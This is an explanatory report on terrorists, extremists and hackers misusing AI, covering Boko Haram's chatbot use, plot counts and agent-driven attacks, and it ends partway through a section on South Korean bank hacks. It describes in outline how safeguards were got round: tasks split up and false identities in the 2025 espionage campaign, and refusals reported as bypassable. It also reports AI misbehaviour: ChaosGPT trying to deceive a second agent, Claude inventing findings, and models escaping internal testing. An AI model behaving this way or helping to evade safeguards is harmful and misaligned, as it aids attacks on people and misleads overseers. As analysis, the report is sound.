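# Misuse of advanced AI by extremist groups and hackers: stolen models, destructive goals and weapons

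## What is the danger, and what has to happen for it to come about?

The danger is that people who want to do serious harm, such as terrorist groups, lone attackers and cybercriminals, could use a capable AI system to help them do it. In the most complete version of this scenario, they get hold of one of the most capable AI models in existence by opening an account, downloading it or stealing it. They give it a violent aim, or first set it to work on making itself more capable. They connect it to weapons, or to other machines that can hurt people, and leave it running until it succeeds.

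That whole sequence remains hypothetical. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper et al., Belfer Center, 2026) treats the first major attack as a future event. It adds that frontier developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States now consider such an attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, a credible concern. Lesser uses have already begun. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram described years of using AI.

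### The basic terms

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, explains them as the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the network's answers. What the model has learned is in the weights, so anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the report's estimate, while copying a file costs almost nothing. An extremist group would therefore be far more likely to obtain somebody else's frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) than to train its own.

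How it could do so depends on how the developer has released the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers send requests through an account without holding the weights. The provider can monitor what customers ask, restrict them, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, and people can use the model where no provider is watching. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag of open-weight models behind the leading closed models at less than a year.

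Developers try to stop harmful use with safeguards such as training models to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. Even so, no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025). Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on selected data, is an ordinary way for a business to adapt a model to its needs, but it can also weaken safeguards.

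An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Uplift is what the model adds to a person's ability to do harm. The monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center (CTC) at West Point, measures uplift against what the same person could assemble from ordinary public sources. A wrong answer gives no uplift, however confident it sounds, and neither does a correct one that a search engine would have found as quickly.

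### Five links

For the full scenario to happen, five things have to be true at once.

| Link | What has to be true | Controls that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Someone wants to cause serious harm and is willing to use AI for it | Policing, intelligence work, efforts against radicalisation, criminal law |
| Access | That person can use a capable model | Customer checks and access limits on hosted models, security for model weights, decisions about publishing weights |
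| Goal | The model will work towards a destructive end | Safeguards: refusal training, filters, monitoring |
| Connection | The model's output reaches something that can do physical harm | Controls on weapons, drones and dangerous materials; security of industrial and military systems |
| Persistence | The work continues, through errors and countermeasures, until the harm happens | Kill-switches (any means of stopping a model or a machine it controls), withdrawal of accounts, active defence, emergency response |

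Breaking any one link in the table is enough to prevent the full scenario. Several of the controls are much older than AI and need no cooperation from an AI company. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) uses toxins as an example. A model that designs a novel poison does harm only if someone can then produce and distribute it. Export controls tied to the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore concentrate on prohibited chemicals and their precursors, and much less on knowledge about them. Anderljung and Hazell call the sequence from capabilities to harm to response the "Misuse Chain", and say that an attacker often has to combine an AI capability with capabilities unrelated to AI.

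A less hopeful reading is that the obstacles to misuse do not fail independently. A company that hosts a model can check who the customer is, block a destructive request, and cut off the account midway through a task. An actor who holds the weights escapes all three controls at once, which is why theft and publication of weights take up so much of the policy debate. For that reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan, combines security for weights with safeguards and access limits. It also includes measures that assume an attacker gets through, such as using AI to quickly patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

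A person can also supply the links that a machine lacks. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then carries out an attack by hand provides the connection and the persistence, and needs only a few useful answers from the model. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* discusses a teenager whom Montreal police arrested on suspicion of planning a school attack, and who allegedly used AI in the planning. If the allegation is right, this would be an example. Cases therefore range from a person with an AI assistant to an AI agent that needs no further help from a person, which is the case the table describes.

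*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt an attack, how often they succeed, and how severe the result is. AI could increase any of the three. Easy access to AI help might lead more people to try, good planning might let more of them succeed, and an AI agent running many machines might make a successful attack more severe. A control that reduces one of these factors may not reduce the others. For example, refusing to help novices could cut the number of successful attacks without making the worst possible attack less severe.

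Every control has drawbacks. Anderljung and Hazell warn of a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a restriction burdens legitimate users more than it hinders attackers. They would restrict AI capabilities only where other measures fall short, the possible harm is high, and the restriction can be targeted. A mass-casualty attack plainly meets the harm condition. It is harder to say whether restrictions can be targeted, because the skills a frontier model needs for legitimate work in chemistry or network security overlap heavily with those an attacker wants.

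### Who might try

Lone individuals act from an ideology, a grievance or a wish for notoriety, and have little money and no team. Uplift matters most to them, since a model can supply expertise that an organisation would find among its own members. Tech Against Terrorism focuses mainly on people who radicalise themselves, largely online, and complains that analysts often conflate them with organisations that direct how their members use AI. It also thinks that uplift for such people builds up over a long exchange, in which a model might correct misunderstandings and remove hesitations. In its view, the usual picture of uplift as one decisive piece of information is wrong for them.

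Organised armed groups fight for political or religious ends, and may have funds, recruits, weapons and sometimes territory. They have least trouble with the step of causing physical harm, but they may lack interest in anything complicated. CTC at West Point's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* says that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and judges many of the feared uses of AI to be speculative. Tech Against Terrorism accepts nearly all of that reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, because a capable open-weight model without safeguards would have those same qualities. Which conclusion is right depends on how simple such a model is to run. The largest ones need far more hardware than anybody has at home, which weakens Tech Against Terrorism's conclusion more for an individual than for a group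 with money.

Criminal hackers know how to break into networks and stay hidden, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their operations. But criminal hackers want money, and few have a reason to want a massacre, which would earn them nothing and attract a lot of police attention. More plausibly, they might steal a model and sell it to someone with a worse purpose.

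State-backed hackers serve a government's aims of espionage, sabotage and military advantage. They have more staff, time and money than any other attackers, and the research organisation RAND puts the best-resourced states at the top of its five-step scale of attackers. They are the most likely to be able to steal a well-guarded model. But others can retaliate against a government's territory and economy, which gives it reasons for restraint that a doomsday cult does not have.

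The people most willing to cause indiscriminate harm are thus mostly the ones least able to obtain a closely held frontier model. This gives some protection, but only while the models remain closely held. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* says AI capabilities will likely begin to spread through both traditional and new routes of transfer. If a state's copy leaks or a developer publishes a comparable model, an individual or cult will no longer need the skills to steal one.

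### Where the idea comes from

Concern about deliberate misuse predates today's chatbots. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause was a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's environment, or changes the system made to itself. This gives eight classes, lettered a to h. Class a covers systems that somebody builds to be dangerous, including military robots and cyberweapons. Class b covers deliberate misuse after deployment, in which a person gives a working system harmful orders, or hacks it and alters what it does. Yampolskiy thought it quite likely that AI would one day be available off the shelf, in a form where the user would "just add goals", which describes today's agents fairly well. He thought this would make class b misuse much easier.

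Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, expected AI made malevolent on purpose to be the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer could include every flaw that other systems have by accident. Yampolskiy also pointed out that a designer may want the predicted dangers, in answer to sceptics of AI risk who said that these were side effects of particular designs and might never appear. The argument shows how bad a malicious design could be, but not whether anyone malicious would have the skill and resources to produce one. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks drawn from the literature, used Yampolskiy's classification as the starting point for its own causal taxonomy. Its example of class b is a person who generates fake news with a language model for political gain.

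A year later Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, argued that AI safety researchers should study malevolent AI openly, as computer security researchers study malware, so that defenders can prepare. They wrote that hundreds of papers had proposed ways to make a machine safe, but that none, to their knowledge, had examined a malevolent one. They said they would withhold details that were useful to malefactors, not obvious and not quickly fixable. They expected attempts to create malevolent AI from militaries, governments, corporations, hackers, criminals and doomsday cults, but did not estimate how many would try. They were torn on openness, because closed software can hide a malicious project from outside scrutiny, but wide release of AI code might let people with little technical skill convert a safe product into a harmful one. The comparison with malware is weak here,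 because a software company can usually patch a flaw once somebody reports it, but nobody can patch copies of a model already on other people's machines.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) brought the subject to a wider policy audience. It had 26 authors, including Yampolskiy, and drew on a workshop held at Oxford in February 2017. It considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It predicted that AI would enlarge existing threats by cheaply doing work that had required skilled human labour, so that more people could mount a given attack, more often and against more targets. It also predicted some attacks that no human team could manage, such as steering every drone in a large swarm, and expected attacks in general to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. One reason it gave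 was that people who attack through a machine need not be present or look at the victim, and so may be more willing to attack.

They also predicted that AI software would spread much more easily than the hardware to run it. This has proved right for open-weight models but not for the leading hosted models, whose developers sell access and keep the weights. That arrangement is close to the "central access licensing models" that Brundage and colleagues had proposed exploring.

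### Misuse and loss of control

Brundage and colleagues set aside harms that nobody intends, and much of the field still treats those harms separately from misuse. In misuse, a person supplies the destructive goal, while in loss of control, one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI itself in misalignment, which is broader than loss of control and covers any AI that knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes the same contrast in its crisis scenarios, varying whether someone is deliberately aiming at the outcome in those about biological weapons, cyberattacks and seizures of power, but not in those about loss of control.

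Misuse by people gives investigators more to work with than an AI agent acting on its own. A human attacker has motives, contacts and communications to trace, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out, and a human campaign unfolds over weeks or months. An AI agent acting on its own has no such network, apart from the trail back to its developer, and might acquire the resources it needs in hours. In a case of misuse, the police can look for the attacker before any model has run.

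The distinction between misalignment and misuse also matters for model design, because reducing one danger can increase the other. Alignment research tries to make an AI reliably pursue the goals people give it. If it succeeds, the AI is less likely to turn against people in general but more useful to whoever gives the orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, though they think alignment that doesn't raise this risk is possible in principle. The danger depends largely on whose goals the model follows. Shah and colleagues define misuse by reference to the developer's intent, which works well while the developer is running the model. But once an extremist group has the weights and has retrained the model, the developer's intent no longer constrains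 it, and the more reliably it obeys the group, the more dangerous it is to everyone else.

Real cases may involve both misuse and loss of control. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company. It is at least as easy to imagine the reverse, in which someone gives an agent a destructive goal, or tells it to improve itself, and later finds that it no longer responds to commands. That would start as misuse and end as loss of control, and the one person in a position to notice early might not want to stop it.

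## What do extremist groups already do with AI?

Extremist groups already use AI to make propaganda, to translate, and to get advice on planning and carrying out attacks. In the best-documented cases, they use ordinary accounts on commercial chatbots, and people still carry out the violence. These users have the intent and access to AI, but they handle the weapons and keep the effort going themselves.

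Propaganda attracted attention first, largely because researchers could see it. According to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), outsiders mostly had to infer how jihadist groups used AI from traces in internet forums and Telegram groups. Until recently, experts thought the groups mainly used it to produce propaganda, disinformation and recruitment material. But groups publish propaganda to be noticed and have every reason to hide what they ask AI about an attack, so anyone watching public channels was bound to see a lot of propaganda and very little planning.

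Even in propaganda, AI has not displaced older tools. In 2024, Islamic State Khorasan Province, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and the surrounding region, introduced an AI-generated news anchor. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the anchor got a lot of publicity but did not become an established method, and extremists kept making most of their audio, video and images with conventional software. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* still predicts that propaganda and recruitment will be among terrorists' most important uses of AI, because they have always sought publicity.

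Supporters also help each other use the tools. The German broadcaster DW cites two staff members of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, who saw Telegram channels devoted to AI. Extremists there exchanged prompts and shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, which suggests they lack the money to run a frontier model of their own.

### The Boko Haram interviews

Much better evidence about attacks came on 10 July 2026, when the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, a field study by the terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich. The title quotes a former commander of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeastern Nigeria. Fighting involving the movement has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Boko Haram's two rival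 factions are the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's network, and a group usually known as JAS, the initials of its Arabic name.

Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the two factions face to face, in 57 interviews, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, which covers African security. Juelich says she held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. By then she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but she told France 24 that she still had to build a lot of trust to get people to talk.

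The interviewees said that outsiders had introduced the tools. Islamic State operatives began training ISWAP around 2023, both in person and online, and former members described repeated sessions up to 2025. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across the faction's territory. A former commander recalled seeing OpenAI's logo for the first time at such a workshop (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). The trainers also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and kept helping afterwards.

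Former members of JAS told Juelich they too had received AI training, but through different jihadist contacts. If so, the training reached two rival organisations by separate routes. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI is spreading through the networks armed groups have long used to share weapons skills and battlefield tactics. She adds that similar training has likely reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the Islamic State runs its provinces as an integrated network and spreads technical skills among them. This inference is reasonable, but the interviews covered only Boko Haram.

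Both factions then set up dedicated AI teams of between five and 20 people. Working behind the front line, the teams questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and trained other members. They also managed accounts on several platforms. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent questions to a commander or team member, who replied with an answer. HSToday points out that such a system outlasts any single member's knowledge. The system also concentrates the group's use of AI in a few people and accounts, so a provider or an army has fewer targets to find and gains more from each one it finds.

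The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said that before attacks, teams asked for help with planning, explosives, and identifying and repairing weapons. During attacks they asked how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards they used the chatbots to review what had gone wrong. ASIS International also lists operational security, logistics and work on armed drones, and *Boko Haram's AI Use Signals Wider Security Threat* mentions translating technical information.

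Some of these requests could have come from any business or army, but others were the kind that safeguards should block. The chatbots sometimes refused, but former members told Juelich that the refusals were manageable and that people with enough training could get past them.

In an interview for the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich calls AI an "operational assistant" for the group. She argues that public debate has focused on catastrophic scenarios, such as chemical and biological weapons, and overlooked the everyday problems a group at war has to solve. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the uses of AI they described were all conventional. A group that already has trained staff, working accounts and a habit of consulting AI for everyday problems would find it easier to try something worse if a model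 made it possible.

### How far to trust the interviews

The study relies on what people remembered, sometimes years later, and has no chat logs to check their memories against. A former fighter can know that the AI team gave advice and that the next attack went better without knowing what the chatbot contributed. This is a particular problem with ordinary fighters, who couldn't use the tools and would have heard the answers second-hand. Commanders and technical specialists were in a better position to know, but they might have had reasons to exaggerate how advanced their unit was or to play down their own part in its work.

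Former Boko Haram members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. But the foreign operatives who taught them to use chatbots belonged to a network with long experience of fighting, and their visits could have improved the group's tactics without chatbots. Practice and captured equipment could have helped too. HSToday reports that the study does not claim AI made possible any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. A passage from the study quoted by ASIS International goes further, describing several improvements that together enabled complex operations that none would have made possible alone. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, so the more modest account is safer.

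Published accounts also differ on how recent the evidence is. ADF Magazine says the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, whereas Chow reports use as late as mid-2025. Most of the evidence concerns 2024, when chatbots were much weaker than today's and could give less help, but also had older safeguards. AI companies told the New York Times that their protections had improved significantly since then, and the study did not test whether the methods former members described would still work.

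Some things count in the study's favour. Juelich spoke to each interviewee about twice on average, which gave her a chance to return to doubtful points. Members of two enemy factions described similar arrangements. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University who has separately studied jihadist groups' use of AI, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. All of this would be hard to explain as invention, so the evidence that the factions organised themselves to use AI is a good deal stronger than the evidence that AI made them more lethal.

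The companies could test some of the claims against their own records. When the Washington Examiner asked for comment, OpenAI said it prohibits terrorist activity, can disable accounts and works with law enforcement. Anthropic said it uses automated safeguards and threat intelligence teams to find and disrupt dangerous activity. In the replies the newspaper reported, neither company said whether it had found Boko Haram accounts. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the newspaper that companies, intelligence agencies and researchers hold different parts of the evidence but have no safe way to combine them. She thinks interviews like Juelich's are imperfect alone but could become very valuable when combined with the other evidence.

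### Individual plots and prosecutions

Evidence about individuals comes mainly from police and courts, and there was very little until recently. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025), Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, set out seven categories of possible terrorist harm from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound). He knew of only one case in which someone had planned an attack in conversation with a chatbot, according to the journalist Nair, and conceded that the absence of AI-enabled attacks might mean people were overstating the problem.

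In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail took a crossbow to Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after discussing the attempt with a chatbot. A court sentenced him to nine years in prison. Such a conversation may encourage a person or make a fantasy feel more real, but that is different from technical help, and an attack with a crossbow requires little technical help.

The number of known cases then grew quickly. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported a marked rise during 2025 in the number of attackers and plotters who used freely available AI products to research and prepare attacks, as earlier plotters had used internet forums, social media and messaging apps. By the end of October 2026, ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. Its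 review analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped the plotters, and deliberately excludes the much larger number of people who only make or share propaganda with AI.

The earlier count of one case and the later count of eleven are not comparable, because Hall was looking for planning conversations with a chatbot, while ICCT counts plots involving generative AI on two continents. Chatbot use also grew enormously among ordinary people over those years, so more plotters would have had a chatbot history even if AI had made none of them more dangerous. Investigators have probably also become more likely to look for such a history.

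The AI's role varies widely between cases. In May 2025 a 16-year-old stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, in southern Finland. DW reports that the attacker had used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto beforehand. Help with a manifesto does not make a knife attack any more deadly, but it may matter if a better-written text reaches more readers and one of them imitates the author.

The deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025 is a more serious example. Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack, as McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*. This does not establish that the chatbot made the attack possible, because an organised cell may also have had manuals, experienced members or contacts abroad. An investigator trying to determine the chatbot's contribution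 would need to know which answers the cell received, whether they were correct, and whether anyone acted on them.

Other cases are too recent to judge. ICCT notes that details are still secret in the case of the Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack. An arrest before an attack also leaves open whether the plan would have worked. A foiled plot is therefore good evidence of what the suspect wanted from a chatbot, but weak evidence that the chatbot made the suspect more capable of carrying out an attack.

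### Counting cases and deaths

Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker, the broadest public count, contained more than 30 cases in which AI had served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 different tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Adam Hadley, the organisation's founder and executive director, gave these figures in July 2026, and WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026) quotes them.

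The tracker is broader than ICCT's review in at least one respect, because it includes killings with no political motive. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, describes the tracker's scope as public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. Studying these together makes sense because a person planning a massacre may want the same help whatever the motive. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) similarly compares four categories of attacker. But the tracker's total is not a count of terrorist attacks, and adding it to ICCT's could count the same plot twice.

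A death is "linked" to AI if AI played some part in the case, whether or not the victim would have lived had the attacker not used it. Suppose a man asks a chatbot when a public building opens, goes there and kills five people. Those five deaths are linked to AI, although he could have found the same information on the building's website. To show that AI caused a death, an investigator would have to establish that the attacker received a useful answer and acted on it, and that without it the attack would have failed, killed fewer people or never taken place. Investigators can often establish from chat logs what the attacker asked and what the chatbot answered, but not what the attacker would have done without it.

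The figure of 70 also doesn't show how the deaths are distributed. Many of the cases may be plots that killed nobody, with a few severe attacks accounting for most of the total. One mass-casualty attack could double the number, even if the attacker had used AI only for something trivial.

The tracker's count of 70 deaths could be too low as a measure of the harm AI caused, because it covers only public cases. Years of AI use inside Boko Haram, for example, went largely unnoticed until Juelich asked former members about it. The tracker would also tend to miss someone who lost their last hesitation over months of talking to a chatbot, if nobody recovered the conversations. But the count could instead be too high, because the attackers might have killed anyway. It is most useful as evidence that real attackers use these tools and that some of them have killed people.

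GNET reviewed the smaller set of cases that were public before Juelich's study. It found none in which generative AI appeared to have provided a capability or technique that was hard to get by other means, or to have enabled a significant shift in capability. It discussed only three cases, and at least two of them may not have been terrorism. Juelich's study does not contradict that finding, since it makes no claim about attacks that would have been impossible without AI. But it undermines the older belief that jihadist groups adopt AI slowly and use it mostly for propaganda.

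The standard of "difficult to obtain by other means" is also a problem because the difficulty depends on who is asking. A student in a European city can search the internet all evening, while a fighter in a camp in rural Nigeria might have to wait for a visiting instructor or experiment. "Trial and error can kill you," one former fighter told Juelich, adding that AI gives accuracy. Information that is easy to find elsewhere may still be valuable to such a person if it comes quickly, in the right language and in answer to the exact question. How much that changes terrorism as a whole is disputed.

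### Ordinary accounts and stolen models

None of these reports describes an extremist group that stole a model's weights or directed an autonomous agent to carry out violence. The Boko Haram factions had accounts and paid subscriptions. The twelve plots ICCT described involved chatbots, and the attackers in Pirkkala and Delhi reportedly used ChatGPT. CSIS expects terrorist organisations to keep relying overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms rather than developing their own frontier systems.

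A group that can get useful advice for the price of a subscription has little reason to attempt the difficult theft of a model, especially one it probably lacks the hardware to run. It also doesn't need an autonomous agent if it has fighters who are willing to do the work. The present pattern depends partly on how easily such groups can use hosted models. If providers became much better at shutting them out, open-weight models would look more attractive. According to WaterISAC, Hadley already regards open-weight models as a particular risk because people can remove their capacity to refuse. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one company do not make society safer if other companies neglect theirs.

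The lack of such cases in the published evidence is only moderately reassuring. A developer whose weights were stolen might not know or might not announce it, and the thief would have good reason to keep quiet. The Boko Haram interviews mostly concern a period when agents were far less capable than they are now. The evidence is also biased towards hosted models, because a provider may keep records that investigators can request, while someone running an open-weight model on their own machine leaves no records with a provider. Extremists may therefore use open-weight models more than the known cases suggest.

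## What happens when someone gives an AI agent a destructive goal?

The result depends mostly on how capable the agent is and what it can access. In 2023 an agent told to destroy humanity searched the web and posted two tweets. Since 2025 spies and criminals have given agents narrower goals, such as breaking into a company and copying its data, and the agents have done much of the work. These users wanted secrets, money or political advantage, and nobody has published a case of an agent working towards a massacre. The hacking cases are therefore the closest available evidence of what an agent might do for an extremist group.

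### Instructions, software and training

The simplest way to give a model a goal is to state it in an instruction. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the goal lasts only while the instruction remains in the text the model is given. A model with good safeguards may refuse a destructive goal, and a provider that hosts the model can see the request.

Someone can instead build the goal into the software around the model. Every agent needs this software to send requests to the model, carry out its answers using tools, and record the results. The software can store the overall goal and give the model only the next task. This makes the model less likely to refuse, because it can refuse only what it recognises as harmful. The provider may still notice a pattern across many requests, and can stop the work by cutting off access to the model, at least until the user connects the software to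 a different one.

Further training can change a model's disposition, meaning how it tends to behave across many situations. The change is in the weights, so it persists without any instruction and is present in every copy. But a disposition is less specific than a goal. A model with a hostile disposition might give cruel advice to anyone who asks, yet have no target or plan. Someone who wanted to use it in an attack would still have to tell it what to do.

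### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an anonymous user gave destructive goals to Auto-GPT, a new open-source program that turned a language model into an agent. The program broke a user's goal into smaller tasks, searched the internet, and saved files that served as its memory. The user named the agent ChaosGPT and posted a video of it at work. According to VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, the agent's goals included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. The user set it to run continuously until it achieved them.

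ChaosGPT began by searching for the most destructive weapons. It found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and planned to tweet about it to attract like-minded followers. It then set up a second agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to help with the research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive it into helping, failed, and went back to searching the web by itself. By the time VICE wrote about ChaosGPT, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

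ChaosGPT failed for two reasons, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* described at the time. Agents of that generation planned badly over long periods and repeated their own mistakes, and ChaosGPT had no means of operating a weapon. It had a goal and permission to keep going, but in practice it could only search, write and post. The video is also poor evidence that the model itself wanted to hurt anyone, because the user had supplied the goals and the agent's threatening explanations followed from them.

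The first of those weaknesses has diminished a great deal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that models trained for long-running tasks can solve difficult, open-ended problems, but that their persistence also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. It paused access, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring that follows a task through all its steps.

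OpenAI was studying unwanted behaviour by its own model, not an attack by a malicious user. But a model that keeps looking for ways round an obstacle would also be more useful to a malicious user if it accepted the goal. Agents have also caused harm without a malicious user. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that models that escaped internal testing have broken into companies.

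### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented hostile use of an AI agent involved a state rather than an extremist group. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later, says the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

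Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, including the move from exploring a network to breaking into it and the final choice of what data to take. In one example from Anthropic, the agent worked on a stage of the attack for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. At its busiest, the operation made several requests a second, far faster than a person could have typed them.

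The figure of 80 to 90 percent measures how much of the work the agent did, not uplift. A state-backed group might have managed the same break-ins without AI by using more people or taking longer. The figure also appears to leave out building the software that ran the agent, which required people who understood both hacking and AI. The group mostly used ordinary, publicly available security tools, so its main technical contribution was connecting them to a model.

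That software stored the overall plan and tracked progress. Claude received separate tasks without the context that would have revealed their malicious purpose, and the operators lied about who they were and why they wanted the work. A person reading only one of those requests might also have been fooled. The campaign is a clear example of a harmful goal built mainly into the software around a model, while the model's own disposition remained broadly what its developer intended.

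Claude also made mistakes that hindered the attackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported obtaining credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Without those checks, the agent could have based later steps on false findings. Such errors give defenders some protection, but developers are trying to eliminate them because they also affect legitimate customers.

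The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with authorities. Refusals had failed to stop the operation, but monitoring let Anthropic end the group's use of those accounts. The bans could not undo the intrusions that had already succeeded, and there was evidence that the group had by then handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

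### Criminals and activists in 2026

Within a year, this way of working had spread well beyond states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) found it among every class of attacker the company investigated in operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations described, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that skill at orchestration now distinguishes high-risk attackers better than technical skill does.

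Some of the largest thefts involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. After breaking into one software provider, they took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let the holder into an account, from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. At an energy company, they claimed to be able to remotely control the current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. If that was true, they had access to physical equipment, but their aim was extortion and Anthropic does not report that they used this access to harm anyone. Anthropic banned the accounts it detected and contacted authorities and victims.

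A case from spring 2026 is more relevant to extremism, because the attacker had a political motive and apparently worked alone. This French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and stole about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist also built a search tool for doxxing, which means publishing someone's private information to expose or intimidate them. For a month, the campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials programs use to access a hosted model. The activity therefore appeared to come from the keys' owners, which made customer checks much less useful. Anthropic disrupted the operation.

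Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The security company Sysdig identified an attack in late June 2026, by an attacker it calls JadePuffer, as the first case of agentic ransomware. The security news site CyberScoop notes that the agent worked from the first exploration of the network through to the ransom note but did not accomplish every step. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, cites an analyst at the security company Expel who thought that a person without much skill was still directing the model. The attacker had not kept the keys to unlock the files and had given no address for payment.

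Those mistakes defeat the purpose of extortion, because the victim has no way to pay and would get nothing by paying. But they would not matter to someone who only wanted to destroy the data. A destructive goal can be easier to achieve than a profitable one, because the attacker doesn't have to negotiate, collect money or keep a promise. Evidence that criminals struggle to make money from agents is therefore only partly reassuring about people who want to cause damage.

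### The South Korean cases

From late September 2026, attackers targeted at least nine South Korean banks. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that breaches of at least seven financial institutions exposed the data of at least 68,000 people, and describes the attacks as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

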